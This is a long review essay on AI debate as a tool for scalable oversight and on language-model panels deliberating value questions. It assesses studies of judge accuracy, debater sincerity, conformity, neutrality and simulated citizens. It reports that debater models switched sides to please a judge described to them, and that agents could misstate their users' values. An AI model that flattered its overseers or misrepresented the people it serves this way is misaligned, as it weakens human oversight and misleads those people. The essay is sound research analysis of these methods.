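Removing the rebuttals changed few verdicts. In the three successful pairs, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's first message. This fits poorly with the idea that debate works by following replies and counter-replies down to a point the judge can settle. A single criticism seems to account for most of debate's effect, at least on these tasks and with models that haven't been trained to debate. Training might teach models to make better use of later rounds.

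Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which part matters more. Still, the condition is plausible and useful. If Bob is no better than Carol at telling whether doctors can take chronic illness out of the survival scores, his objection gives her little reason to change her mind. And if she only repeats what he says, his objection won't help her even when he is right.

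### Without the answer key

Carro and colleagues considered using politically polarised subjects, on which people have stronger beliefs, but decided against it because these often have no known answer.

Without the answer key, the researchers would have known only that 25% of judges changed their verdict after a debate and 43% after a consultancy, and that average confidence rose by 10 points with debate and 16 with consultancy. If they had treated changed verdicts or increased confidence as success, they would have chosen consultancy, which did not help judges on average. Consultancy also changed more verdicts than debate in the COVID-19 experiment, 37% compared with 26%.

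A judge's confidence can help show whether a verdict is right, but researchers need an answer key to check this. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for judges overall. An overseer could therefore reasonably rely more on confident verdicts about factual questions, such as those about supersonic aircraft. There is no answer key for whether a lottery is fair, so a judge's confidence might mean that she has thought carefully or that she has never doubted her first impression.

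The reasons judges give are not a reliable substitute either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged debates about stories and could explain their verdicts. The researchers coded each explanation for the main kind of evidence the judge relied on, whether the judge noticed arguments that played on biases, how the judge understood the task, and whether the judge expressed uncertainty. Only the kind of evidence was associated with accuracy, and that association varied by story. In "Our Quarterback Is Missing", 63% of judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 76% of those who relied on something else.

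The condition Elasky and colleagues propose also depends on an answer key. They could measure whether the critic was better than the judge because they could run the programs and check the puzzles, but there is no comparable way to score Bob on how often he correctly identifies an unfair policy.

The hospital's overseer could still use answer keys for the factual parts of the debate. They could ask Carol to judge debates about past patients' survival rates, then check her verdicts against the records to see how often false arguments mislead her. If she is often misled, the overseer has good reason to worry about her verdict on the lottery. Good results would be encouraging about the facts, but they wouldn't show that she can tell a good argument about fairness from a bad one. Researchers have not yet established that the benefit of a debate carries over from one question about supersonic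 aircraft to another, and questions about survival rates and fairness have much less in common.

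## What happens when AI systems debate moral and other value questions?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested a version of the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They argue that lying means asserting something you believe to be false, whether or not it is false. In that sense Bob can lie about the hospital's choice, even though neither the lottery nor the ranking is itself a lie, by defending the lottery when he believes that Alice is right. So they measured what their debaters believed beforehand, then checked whether debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed.

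### What the debaters believed

The researchers collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were moral dilemmas, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked each of four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times and counted a model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model became inconsistent, which left 145.

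On those 145 the models hardly wavered. The researchers measured this by asking each question six times and calculating the entropy of the replies,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of replies that gave a particular answer. Entropy is 0 if all six replies agree, and one stray reply in six gives 0.45. GPT-4o's average was 0.012, which works out to a single stray reply on only four of the 145 questions.

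A model can answer steadily without holding a belief, since it may just repeat a stock reply from its training, and Carro and colleagues admit that their method is fairly weak. The screening also removed the questions on which the models were unsure, which probably included many of the hardest. The remaining questions include whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, and whether to joke about the height of a shopper who can't reach a shelf. Few people would call these moral questions contested.

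The four models also seem to have shared many beliefs, which matters a great deal for interpreting the results. For example, they consistently chose obeying the law over keeping a promise when the two conflicted.

### Picking a side to please the judge

In some of the debates, one debater chose which side to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to clash with the debater's beliefs. For example, a model that valued duty above retribution might read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

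When given a description of the judge, all four models often switched to the side that judge would like. They rarely switched without a description. Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, though the models' instructions made winning their primary objective, and a person playing to win would probably do the same. The switching is still a concern, because training a debater on a judge's verdicts also gives it the objective of winning.

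Having an opponent did not reliably reduce switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would contradict them, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. If Carol were known to dislike lotteries and the hospital let its debaters choose sides, both might ask to defend the ranking. Assigning the sides would ensure that she heard a case for each policy, but Bob could still pick whichever reasons for the lottery flattered her most.

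Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates. The researchers told it to be objective and gave it no persona, so the vindictive judge did not exist. Debaters who switched sides were catering to opinions the real judge had never been given, which may have lost them debates.

### Did sincerity help them win?

Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words. In the main set of debates the two sides wrote simultaneously, every pair of models argued every question both ways round, and the judge read each debate twice with the order of the speeches reversed. The researchers summarised the results with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. The chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

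*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are their ratings. The strongest debater, o3, had a rating of 111 and the weakest, Gemini, had −88, so the formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini. It actually won 80% of their debates.

Carro and colleagues rated each model as two competitors, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it. All four models did better when arguing for what they believed, and so did consultants. The researchers conclude that this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

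The judge's behaviour suggests a more mundane explanation, that its verdict depended much more on the side than on who was defending it. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of verdicts that went to the side the judge chose more often. The average was 77.7% in consultancy, 85.9% in debates where the speakers took turns and 84.5% in simultaneous debates. Random choices would have averaged about 64%, 61% and 58% respectively, because small samples are rarely split evenly. Always choosing the stronger debater in the simultaneous debates would have produced an average of only 50%, since each model argued both sides equally often.

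In consultancy, four of the eight consultants on each question argued for each side. The judge chose the same side 77.7% of the time, so consultants arguing for its less favoured side can have won at most about 45% of their sessions, even though nobody argued against them.

Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. They did not measure those beliefs, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had broadly similar training to the debaters and may well have shared their beliefs. Suppose all five models favour the hospital's ranking, and the judge picks that ranking 85% of the time however well anyone argues. Debaters would then win 85% of debates when arguing for their own belief and 15% when arguing against it, a gap of about 300 Elo points, even if they found it no harder to argue insincerely.

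A consistent judge isn't necessarily biased, though. Any competent judge should reject the trainer's false qualifications in every debate, because the case against them is better. Legal scholars face the same difficulty with human judges, who should be open to persuasion but shouldn't side with a lawyer just because they are the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study this with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the human judges. They give model judges arguments from stronger and weaker advocates and measure how much the advocate affects the verdict. This can identify a judge that is too easily swayed, but a judge that no advocate can sway may have understood the case or may have settled on a verdict before considering the arguments.

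### An experiment that could tell the difference

To separate sincerity from shared beliefs, researchers need debaters who disagree. Suppose that Bob's model favours the lottery when asked in private and Alice's favours the ranking. Both models should argue both sides against the same opponents, before the same judges, whose own views the researchers have recorded. If *w* is the share of debates that a model wins, the effect of sincerity is

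[*w*(Bob, lottery) − *w*(Bob, ranking)] − [*w*(Alice, lottery) − *w*(Alice, ranking)].

If the judges lean towards the lottery, or the lottery simply has better arguments, both models should gain by defending it, and the gain should cancel out. So should any difference in general skill. Here are two ways the results might look:

| | Bob for lottery | Bob for ranking | Alice for lottery | Alice for ranking | Effect of sincerity |
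|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the side matters | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0 points |
| Sincerity helps | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |

The researchers should then repeat the comparison with judges who lean the other way, because an advantage that appeared only with sympathetic judges would be a poor basis for oversight. The practical obstacle is finding enough questions on which capable models firmly disagree, and the screening by Carro and colleagues suggests there may not be many. If there are too few, researchers could train two copies of a model to hold opposite views.

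Even if sincere debaters won much more often, that would be less reassuring for values than for facts. A debater with good access to the facts is more likely to believe true things, so a judge who follows the more sincere debater will tend to learn something. Nobody has shown that models have comparably good access to what is fair. If sincere debaters win, debate may mostly lead the judge towards the moral views the models already had, including the mistaken ones.

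### Better-rated arguments that lost

Carro and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments without telling it what the debater believed. For each question, they gave it one argument that a model had made for its own belief and one insincere argument that the same model had made against that belief. GPT-5-chat rated the insincere arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though the insincere side usually lost. The insincere arguments also attacked the opponent more.

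The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort, so liars tell more elaborate stories. Psychologists have found this in people, but it is unclear whether it applies to language models. The effort might instead come from the position being defended. "Don't invent qualifications" hardly needs an argument, whereas anyone defending the trainer has to find something to say. Because the two arguments in each pair were for opposite sides, comparing them can't distinguish an insincere debater from one with a harder position to defend. Comparing Alice's and Bob's arguments for the same policy would separate these two explanations.

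An overseer who saw only the argument ratings would often have expected the wrong side to win. Whatever its cause, this split between ratings and verdicts is a problem for an overseer who hoped to use argument quality as evidence for a verdict. The judge may have followed its prior beliefs and failed to respond to the better arguments, or it may have been right while GPT-5-chat gave high ratings for polish. Some of the gap may also arise because different models gave the verdicts and the ratings, and one read whole debates while the other read single arguments.

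### Does the last word win?

Each pair of models had 290 turn-based debates, so the first and second speakers should each have won about 145 if order made no difference. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more.

The second speaker's advantage could come from giving the last speech, which nobody gets to answer. But the first speaker also chose its side to suit the imaginary judge, and the second speaker had to take the other side. Suppose o3 and GPT-4o both favour the ranking, and both read that the judge loves lotteries. Whichever model opens will pick the lottery and leave the ranking to the other. A judge who shares the models' beliefs will then choose the second speaker in either case, even if speaking order itself has no effect.

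Carro and colleagues say that trading places rules out such imbalances, but it does so only when the two models choose opposite sides. Assigning sides at random would have resolved this. Speaking last may well still be an advantage. In the COVID-19 and climate debates, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first. To avoid this problem in their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, a sensible precaution that takes almost no extra effort.

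### Models that argue until they agree

Order had an even larger effect when models discussed moral dilemmas without a judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 of the most divisive dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Two models each gave a verdict and an explanation, read each other's, and continued until they agreed or reached four rounds. The possible verdicts included that the writer, the others, everyone or nobody was at fault.

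The models agreed at once on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas. What happened to the rest depended on which models were talking. When both answered at the same time, the published rates imply the following:

| Pair | Dilemmas disputed at first | Share in which each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 339 | Claude 83%, GPT-4.1 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 470 | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |
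| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 464 | GPT-4.1 1%, Gemini 89% |

GPT-4.1 kept its verdicts once it had given them, but that does not necessarily mean it had better arguments. When the models took turns and GPT-4.1 went second, so that it saw Claude's verdict before giving its own, it agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time. Claude was less likely to agree when it went second. It agreed with GPT-4.1 in only about 40% of first rounds, compared with 66% when neither model could see the other's verdict.

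Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate these tendencies with a statistical model. It gives each verdict *v* a score,

*θ* + *φ* + *α*·(1 if the model chose *v* last round) + *γ*₁·(votes for *v* in earlier rounds) + *γ*₂·(votes for *v* so far this round),

and a verdict's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Here *θ* is the model's general liking for the verdict, *φ* reflects the particular dilemma, *α* measures stubbornness, and the two *γ* terms measure conformity. For GPT-4.1, *γ*₂ was 2.22, so each vote it had just seen for a verdict multiplied the odds of choosing that verdict by about nine. If it would otherwise have had a 25% chance of blaming the writer, one such vote would raise the chance to about 75%. For Claude, the same vote made almost no difference.

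To measure whether a debate changed a judge's mind, the overseer has to ask for a verdict beforehand, and giving one may make some judges stick to it, as the opening speeches may have done to the students in Geneva. With a model judge, the overseer can easily avoid this by asking one copy for its prior belief and giving the debate to another. With human judges, the overseer would have to ask only some of them beforehand and compare the groups.

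The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify up to five values in each explanation, from a list of 48. GPT-4.1's explanations appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude's and Gemini's appealed more to constructive dialogue and empathy. The researchers measured the similarity between two models' values by dividing the number of values both mentioned by the number either mentioned. This similarity rose by 30% to 60% in disputes that ended in agreement, but by only 6% to 17% in those that did not.

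A model that adopts its opponent's verdict has to explain it, and the obvious way is to borrow the values the opponent has just used to defend it. The change in values may therefore have followed the change in verdict, even though it looks like people coming to share reasons as well as a conclusion. The values the models mentioned were also easy to alter. When the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy, the models mentioned it 20% to 40% more, but the course of the debates stayed largely the same. So a change in the values a debater mentions is weak evidence that anything else about its judgement has changed.

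Even the persona a developer gives a debater can affect the result. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality, and had pairs who disagreed debate 131 relationship dilemmas. Ideology and personality mattered most. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones argued for longer and agreed less. As the debates went on, the models became more confident and made fewer appeals to emotion or authority. An overseer might take the calmer tone as a sign of better reasoning, but the outcome still depended partly on the assigned personas. Rerunning the hospital debate with different personas would be a useful invariance test, because Bob's personality should not affect who gets the drug.

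### Do model judges stay neutral?

Chatbots often say that both sides of a controversial question have a point. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether models stay as neutral when they act as judges. They assembled about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste, and tested each of five models in three ways. As a writer, the model answered the question itself and could call it debatable. As a judge, it compared two short answers written by another copy of itself and could declare a tie. In a debate, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third chose a winner or declared a tie.

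The table shows how many percentage points less often each model was neutral as a judge than as a writer.

| Model | Political and other controversies: short answers | Political and other controversies: debate | Moral dilemmas: short answers | Moral dilemmas: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84 | 75 | 45 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 58 | 54 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90 | 71 | 34 | 30 |
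| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 35 | 58 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87 | 59 | 69 | 67 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the balance in a model's written answers may be superficial. But part of the drop has a more innocent explanation, because choosing the winner of a debate is not the same as taking a side. Someone can think that the lottery question is open and still think that Bob argued badly. On the controversies, every model was more likely to declare a tie after a full debate than after two short answers. The replies may have made the judges a little more likely to treat both sides as having a case.

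The researchers then mixed the models, so that each judged debates between copies of every other model. The rate of ties depended almost entirely on which model was judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever models were debating. These results show only that judges keep their usual rate of ties. Radharapu and colleagues conclude from them that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters, but a judge could declare a tie in 10% of debates and still let the debaters decide who won the other 90%. The consistency that Carro and colleagues measured is better evidence of a fixed stance, and their judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model least inclined to declare a tie.

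Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is not always a virtue. The hospital still has to decide what to do with the drug, and a judge who declares a tie leaves that decision to someone else. But a model's verdict is a poor guide for an overseer who wants to know whether a question is open, because the same model may call the question debatable in one role and pick a winner in another.

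### Where are the human judges?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether judging AI debates on value questions improves people's judgement. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier debate experiments that year and listed only one on subjective questions, their own 2025 study, which used a model as the judge.

In the closest study to this question, *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues*, Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write 40 debates on topics from Japanese school debating championships and set them to synthetic rap. One debate asked whether Japan should charge for ambulances, and the rapper against it said that "lives can't be measured, by nickels or dollars". Six students each watched 20 of the battles, each about a minute and a half long. The students listed 254 opinions and points for discussion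 before watching, and added 247 new ones afterwards.

The students changed their position in 63 of 120 cases (52.5%), but in 21 of those they had started out undecided. Excluding those 21 cases, they changed position in 42 of 99. Mibayashi and colleagues describe the changes as thoughtful reconsideration, but with six students and no control group, they could also come from a catchy rhyme or from answering the same question twice in a few minutes. The new points are more interesting because debate should raise considerations that the judge had missed, but nobody checked whether the points were true or whether they influenced anyone's position.

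An earlier experiment, *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), compared the opinions of 20 people before and after they read debates that models held with themselves. The 16 questions covered subjects such as religion, race and feminism. This design, too, measures how far people's opinions move but not whether the changes are justified.

Other researchers have tested people's responses to a single AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several lives by causing one death, and then read a model's arguments against their judgement. More than 30% reversed it completely. The study didn't compare the model's arguments with a person's, so the figure doesn't show that AI is unusually persuasive. But the model argued against whatever each person had said, so it probably talked some people out of the view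 that it talked others into, and those changes can't all have been improvements. A second debater might have prevented some of them, as it did with claims about science. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a reply to the model's arguments.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a standard for judging such changes in opinion. It randomly assigned people to chat with different models about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, then compared their changes in opinion with those of the poll participants. It included a control group because half of the twelve topics concerned AI chatbots, and using one could teach people something about them. The same comparison would work for a debate between two AIs. Value questions have no answer key, so the debate would be judged against the considered opinions of ordinary citizens, which is better than counting changed minds.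 But a poll can be a poor standard. Repetition swayed some opinions at EuroPolis, and an AI that repeated itself enough might produce the same shift.

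## Can panels of language models replace human judges on value questions?

People are too slow and expensive to judge the thousands of debates that training requires. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites earlier work in which panels of small models judged as well as one larger model at a fraction of the cost. On value questions, a panel could also make the verdict depend less on one judge's moral leanings, and it would let the overseer calculate a DRI. The hospital might therefore consider replacing Carol, Dan and Eve with three language models.

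Discussion can make models more accurate when a question has a correct answer. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to estimate the number of plastic discs in a jar from photographs. Mixed groups of three then discussed their estimates in messages of about seven words and tried to agree. Individual estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.0 before the discussion and about 2.5 afterwards. The agreed estimates were also better than the average of the group's starting estimates, so the improvement did not come from averaging alone. Groups made up of copies of one model did not improve.

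The mixed groups probably gained because their members made different mistakes. But if one model favours the hospital's lottery and another favours the ranking, neither has to be mistaken. Diversity is still useful on value questions because it makes it more likely that one member raises a consideration the others would miss, and that the panel includes the outlooks of people who have to live with the policy.

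### Models on citizens' questions

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Maurice Flechtner sets three conditions that are necessary, but not sufficient, for a group of models to count as deliberating. Its members must argue well, which Flechtner measures with AQuA, the automated score for online comments. Their DRI must rise, meaning that their agreement on what to do more closely matches their agreement on the considerations. They must also start with a real range of views, measured by the distance between their survey answers.

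Flechtner gave groups of five agents twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, health care and the future of an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The models were versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. There were eleven configurations, which included models with and without extended reasoning and two groups that mixed models from different companies. Some groups received only an instruction to deliberate. Others received "normative" instructions to give reasons, consider the common good, engage with each other's arguments and avoid premature consensus. The rest answered the survey twice without discussion. Flechtner ran every combination of topic, configuration and condition five times, for a total of 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion.

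| | Model groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, 0–4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The model figures for DRI and diversity come from the groups with normative instructions.

The AQuA scores differ by only about a tenth of the standard deviation of the human scores. But the transcripts were less impressive. Flechtner found that agents rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged each other's basic assumptions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually elaborating different parts of a view they all shared.

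The DRI figures in the table are hard to compare directly. The figure for models is their gain minus the change in groups that only repeated the survey, while the human figure is a simple before-and-after difference. Citizens' assemblies also give people briefings and much more time than two rounds of discussion. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from −0.004 to 0.076 for the models and from 0.026 to 0.196 for people. The models probably gained less than people, but it is not certain that they gained only a third as much.

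### Did the models gain anything?

*The Deliberative Deficit* seems inconsistent about whether the models' gain is statistically significant. Its table reports a *p*-value of 0.015 after Holm correction, which raises *p*-values to account for testing several hypotheses at once. But its text says the pooled effect "does not survive Holm correction at the topic level".

*Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026), a conference paper on the same experiment, helps to reconcile them. It gives an uncorrected *p*-value of 0.005 for the average effect across all topics. Correcting for three tests would multiply that by three, which produces the 0.015 in the table. So the average effect is still significant after correction, but no effect on any individual topic is.

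The average effect also has a confidence interval that includes zero, even though its *p*-value is low. This is possible because the two are calculated for different purposes. For the *p*-value, Flechtner shuffled the instructions among runs on the same topic to test whether the normative instructions made a difference on these twelve topics. For the interval, Flechtner resampled the topics to estimate how the instructions would do on similar topics. The instructions probably helped on these twelve topics, but they might not help on another, such as how to allocate ten courses of a drug.

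Much of the average gain of 0.029 comes from one topic, the Fremantle bridge. Its gain was about 0.24, the largest of all. Every topic had the same number of runs, so the bridge contributes about 0.02 of the average. The other eleven topics have an average gain of only about 0.01.

The effect was negative on some ethically contested topics, including Swiss health-care reform and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that discussion among models works better on concrete, local questions, where it is fairly clear which considerations support which option, and fails where values are in dispute. This would be bad news for the hospital, but the evidence is weak. The results for single topics aren't statistically significant after correction, and the bridge question also involved values, since the survey asked people whether the bridge was irreplaceable heritage and whether replacing it would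 diminish the town. Flechtner's explanation may be right, but someone needs to test it on topics chosen in advance.

### Starting too much alike

The model groups started with about a third as much diversity as people, but the design probably exaggerates this difference. In nine of the eleven configurations, all five agents were copies of one model and answered the same survey at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply every time, so they had little opportunity to disagree. The groups that mixed different models are a fairer test, and they started with a diversity score of about 9.5, half the human level.

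Flechtner also stresses that people's views moved closer together during deliberation while the models' views moved slightly apart. That could be another effect of where the models started, because agents who begin with almost identical answers can't get much closer. The models may also have had less room to raise their DRI, since a group with identical answers already has the maximum score of 1.

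Even so, if five copies of one model all prefer the hospital's ranking, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different backgrounds. Agreement among models from different companies is stronger evidence, but still weaker than agreement among those five people.

The developer could instead tell each judge to hold a different set of values. Flechtner tried this in a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, using two models. An algorithm sorted the people in each assembly into five clusters by how they rated the considerations. A model then wrote a short profile of each cluster's outlook. One profile described the Fremantle bridge as "the living spine of our collective memory". A second model read each profile and guessed which survey statements the cluster felt most strongly about. Flechtner accepted a profile if the second model correctly identified at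 least three of the top five.

The profiles raised starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. One reason is that every cluster received one agent, whatever its size. In an energy forum with 29 participants, one agent represented fourteen people and another represented a single person. But the extra diversity did not raise the DRI:

| Change during discussion | Agents with profiles | People |
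|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on options | −0.008 | +0.104 |
| DRI | −0.058 (not significant) | +0.099 |

Flechtner infers that the models tended to adjust their considerations to match their preferences, the reverse of what people do. The figures don't support this inference, because if the models had changed their considerations to fit their rankings of the options, the two would have matched better and the DRI would have risen.

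Agents who kept their rankings may just have been following their instructions. Each profile had to describe the policies its holder would support or oppose, and Flechtner told the agents to hold their viewpoint consistently in both the discussion and the survey.

The pilot therefore doesn't establish that models can't reconcile different values, but it does reveal a dilemma in assembling a panel. Judges without assigned values tend to resemble each other, while those with assigned values may defend them whatever they hear. Jang and colleagues found similar behavior in GPT-6 Sol's agents, where a one-line reminder of an agent's position was enough to stop them from changing sides.

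### Comparing models with people who have deliberated

In *An Emergent Understanding of Human-AI Collaboration in Deliberation* (2025), Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who wrote the *deliberr* software, gave 54 models the surveys from 24 human forums and compared each model's answers with those the forums' 526 participants gave after deliberating. Flechtner reports that people had an average DRI of 0.34 and models 0.18, and that people did better in 19 of the 24 cases.

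People consistently outscored 23 of the 54 models, but the other 31 were on a par with people on average across the cases. A group of weak models could therefore have pulled down the models' overall average. However, 24 cases may be too few to reveal a moderate difference between those 31 models and people.

The comparison also favours people, because they had discussed the issue together, while the models had neither taken part nor read a transcript. A newcomer who filled in the survey might also have fitted poorly with the group. Comparing the models with newcomers would be fairer, and the hospital could easily include some.

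*Triage Against the Machine*, an earlier study by Veri and Niemeyer, found a larger gap between AI and human deliberation on the regulation of human genome editing. They concluded that AI did well on specific matters but "dramatically fails to match human deliberation". The later finding that most models were on a par with people makes that conclusion look too sweeping, although the two studies covered different issues.

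### Simulated citizens

The hospital might want a panel that reflects the public it serves. Jang and colleagues tested whether a model can provide one by giving GPT-6 Sol profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys. The share choosing a given position differed from the share in the real survey by an average of 31 percentage points. Nearly all the personas preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents.

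The personas did no better at showing which groups of people disagreed. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group favoured a position more than another in the real survey, the personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 and reversed it in 51. Personas with full biographies matched the survey about as closely as personas with only four demographic facts.

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into discussion groups of six, and between 35% and 50% of GPT-6 Sol's agents changed sides over three rounds. To check whether the arguments had caused this, the researchers reran the same agents in isolation, with each seeing only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models tested, the average number of agents on each side at the end differed by less than half an agent between the discussions and the isolated runs. Discussion had some effect in individual groups, mostly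 on the one question that had divided GPT-6 Sol's personas from the start.

A model judge could likewise appear to learn from Alice and Bob when it would have changed its mind just by writing about the lottery on its own. An overseer can test for this by having another copy of the judge write about the question for the same number of rounds without seeing the debate.

Jang and colleagues also tried to reproduce a real deliberative poll. In 2017, South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then discussed the reactors. The table gives the share who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

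| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six sets of agents ended with a majority for stopping it. The models didn't differ because they were unaware of the real result, since they could state it when the researchers asked directly. The real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators, which the simulation lacked, but that can't explain why most of the models already differed from the panel at the start.

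In a further test, Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their position and varied only its stated source. GPT-6 Sol's agents switched sides 75% of the time when the argument had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, 18% when it was attributed to another participant, and 93% when it was presented as their own previous statement. It is hard to think of a good reason for a judge to trust an expert less than an unnamed source, though there may be good reasons to trust some speakers more than others. An overseer could give a model judge the same speech under several source labels and see whether the verdict changes.

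Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments for people to consider. Over three rounds, the average number of distinct reasons each agent gave rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and about three-quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. A hospital could use a list of these reasons without assuming that the agents' votes represent anyone. It would still need to ask patients and staff which reasons were missing, because the surveys measured people's opinions and not their arguments.

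### The Habermas Machine

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that used models to predict people's preferences but left the final ranking to the people themselves. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements that the group might accept. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show. The members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised version.

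*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, written by members of the team, makes the case for the system. People endorsed its statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided after using it. Its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight. The simulated election contributed most to how much people liked the results. It predicted preferences well, possibly because the model worked from an opinion each person had written, whereas the simulated Koreans were based only on profiles.

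The team's main argument is that a mediator that drafts statements in seconds could let many more people take part in public consultation. The United States took 20 years to reform its rules for allocating donated kidneys through such consultation, and few hospitals can wait that long. The mediator's designers can also choose a voting rule that gives more weight to minorities, and critics can inspect that rule. The essay acknowledges that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and a fair voting rule would not fully correct that.

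Flechtner objects that people can like a statement without having reasoned their way to common ground. Suppose the system proposed that "the hospital should treat every patient fairly and save as many lives as it can." Carol, Dan and Eve might all rank this first, and so might Alice and Bob, because it avoids the choice between the lottery and the ranking. Flechtner argues that the 2024 results leave open whether people had taken in each other's reasons, but doesn't claim that the results are wrong. A DRI survey before and after would help show whether they had.

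Other critics object to the format. Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system puts too much value on agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, finding consensus without human interaction is not deliberation. These criticisms matter most to someone who values discussion between citizens for its own sake. A defender could reply that members respond to each other indirectly, through the statements they criticise, and that a shy person may contribute more in writing than in a group discussion.

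Later evidence strengthens the worry about relying on what people like. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied groups facilitated by language models. Participants said they preferred these facilitators mainly because they were inclusive, but participation was no more equal. People also trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitator steered the outcome. Hospital staff's approval of a panel's verdict would help put the policy into practice, but it would be weak evidence that the panel had judged well.

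In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues take the idea further by having AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine, is a co-author. They argue that this could allow participation on an unprecedented scale, but that it brings alignment problems researchers poorly understand. For example, an agent may misstate its user's values and then negotiate skilfully for the wrong ones.

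### Does a judge have to deliberate?

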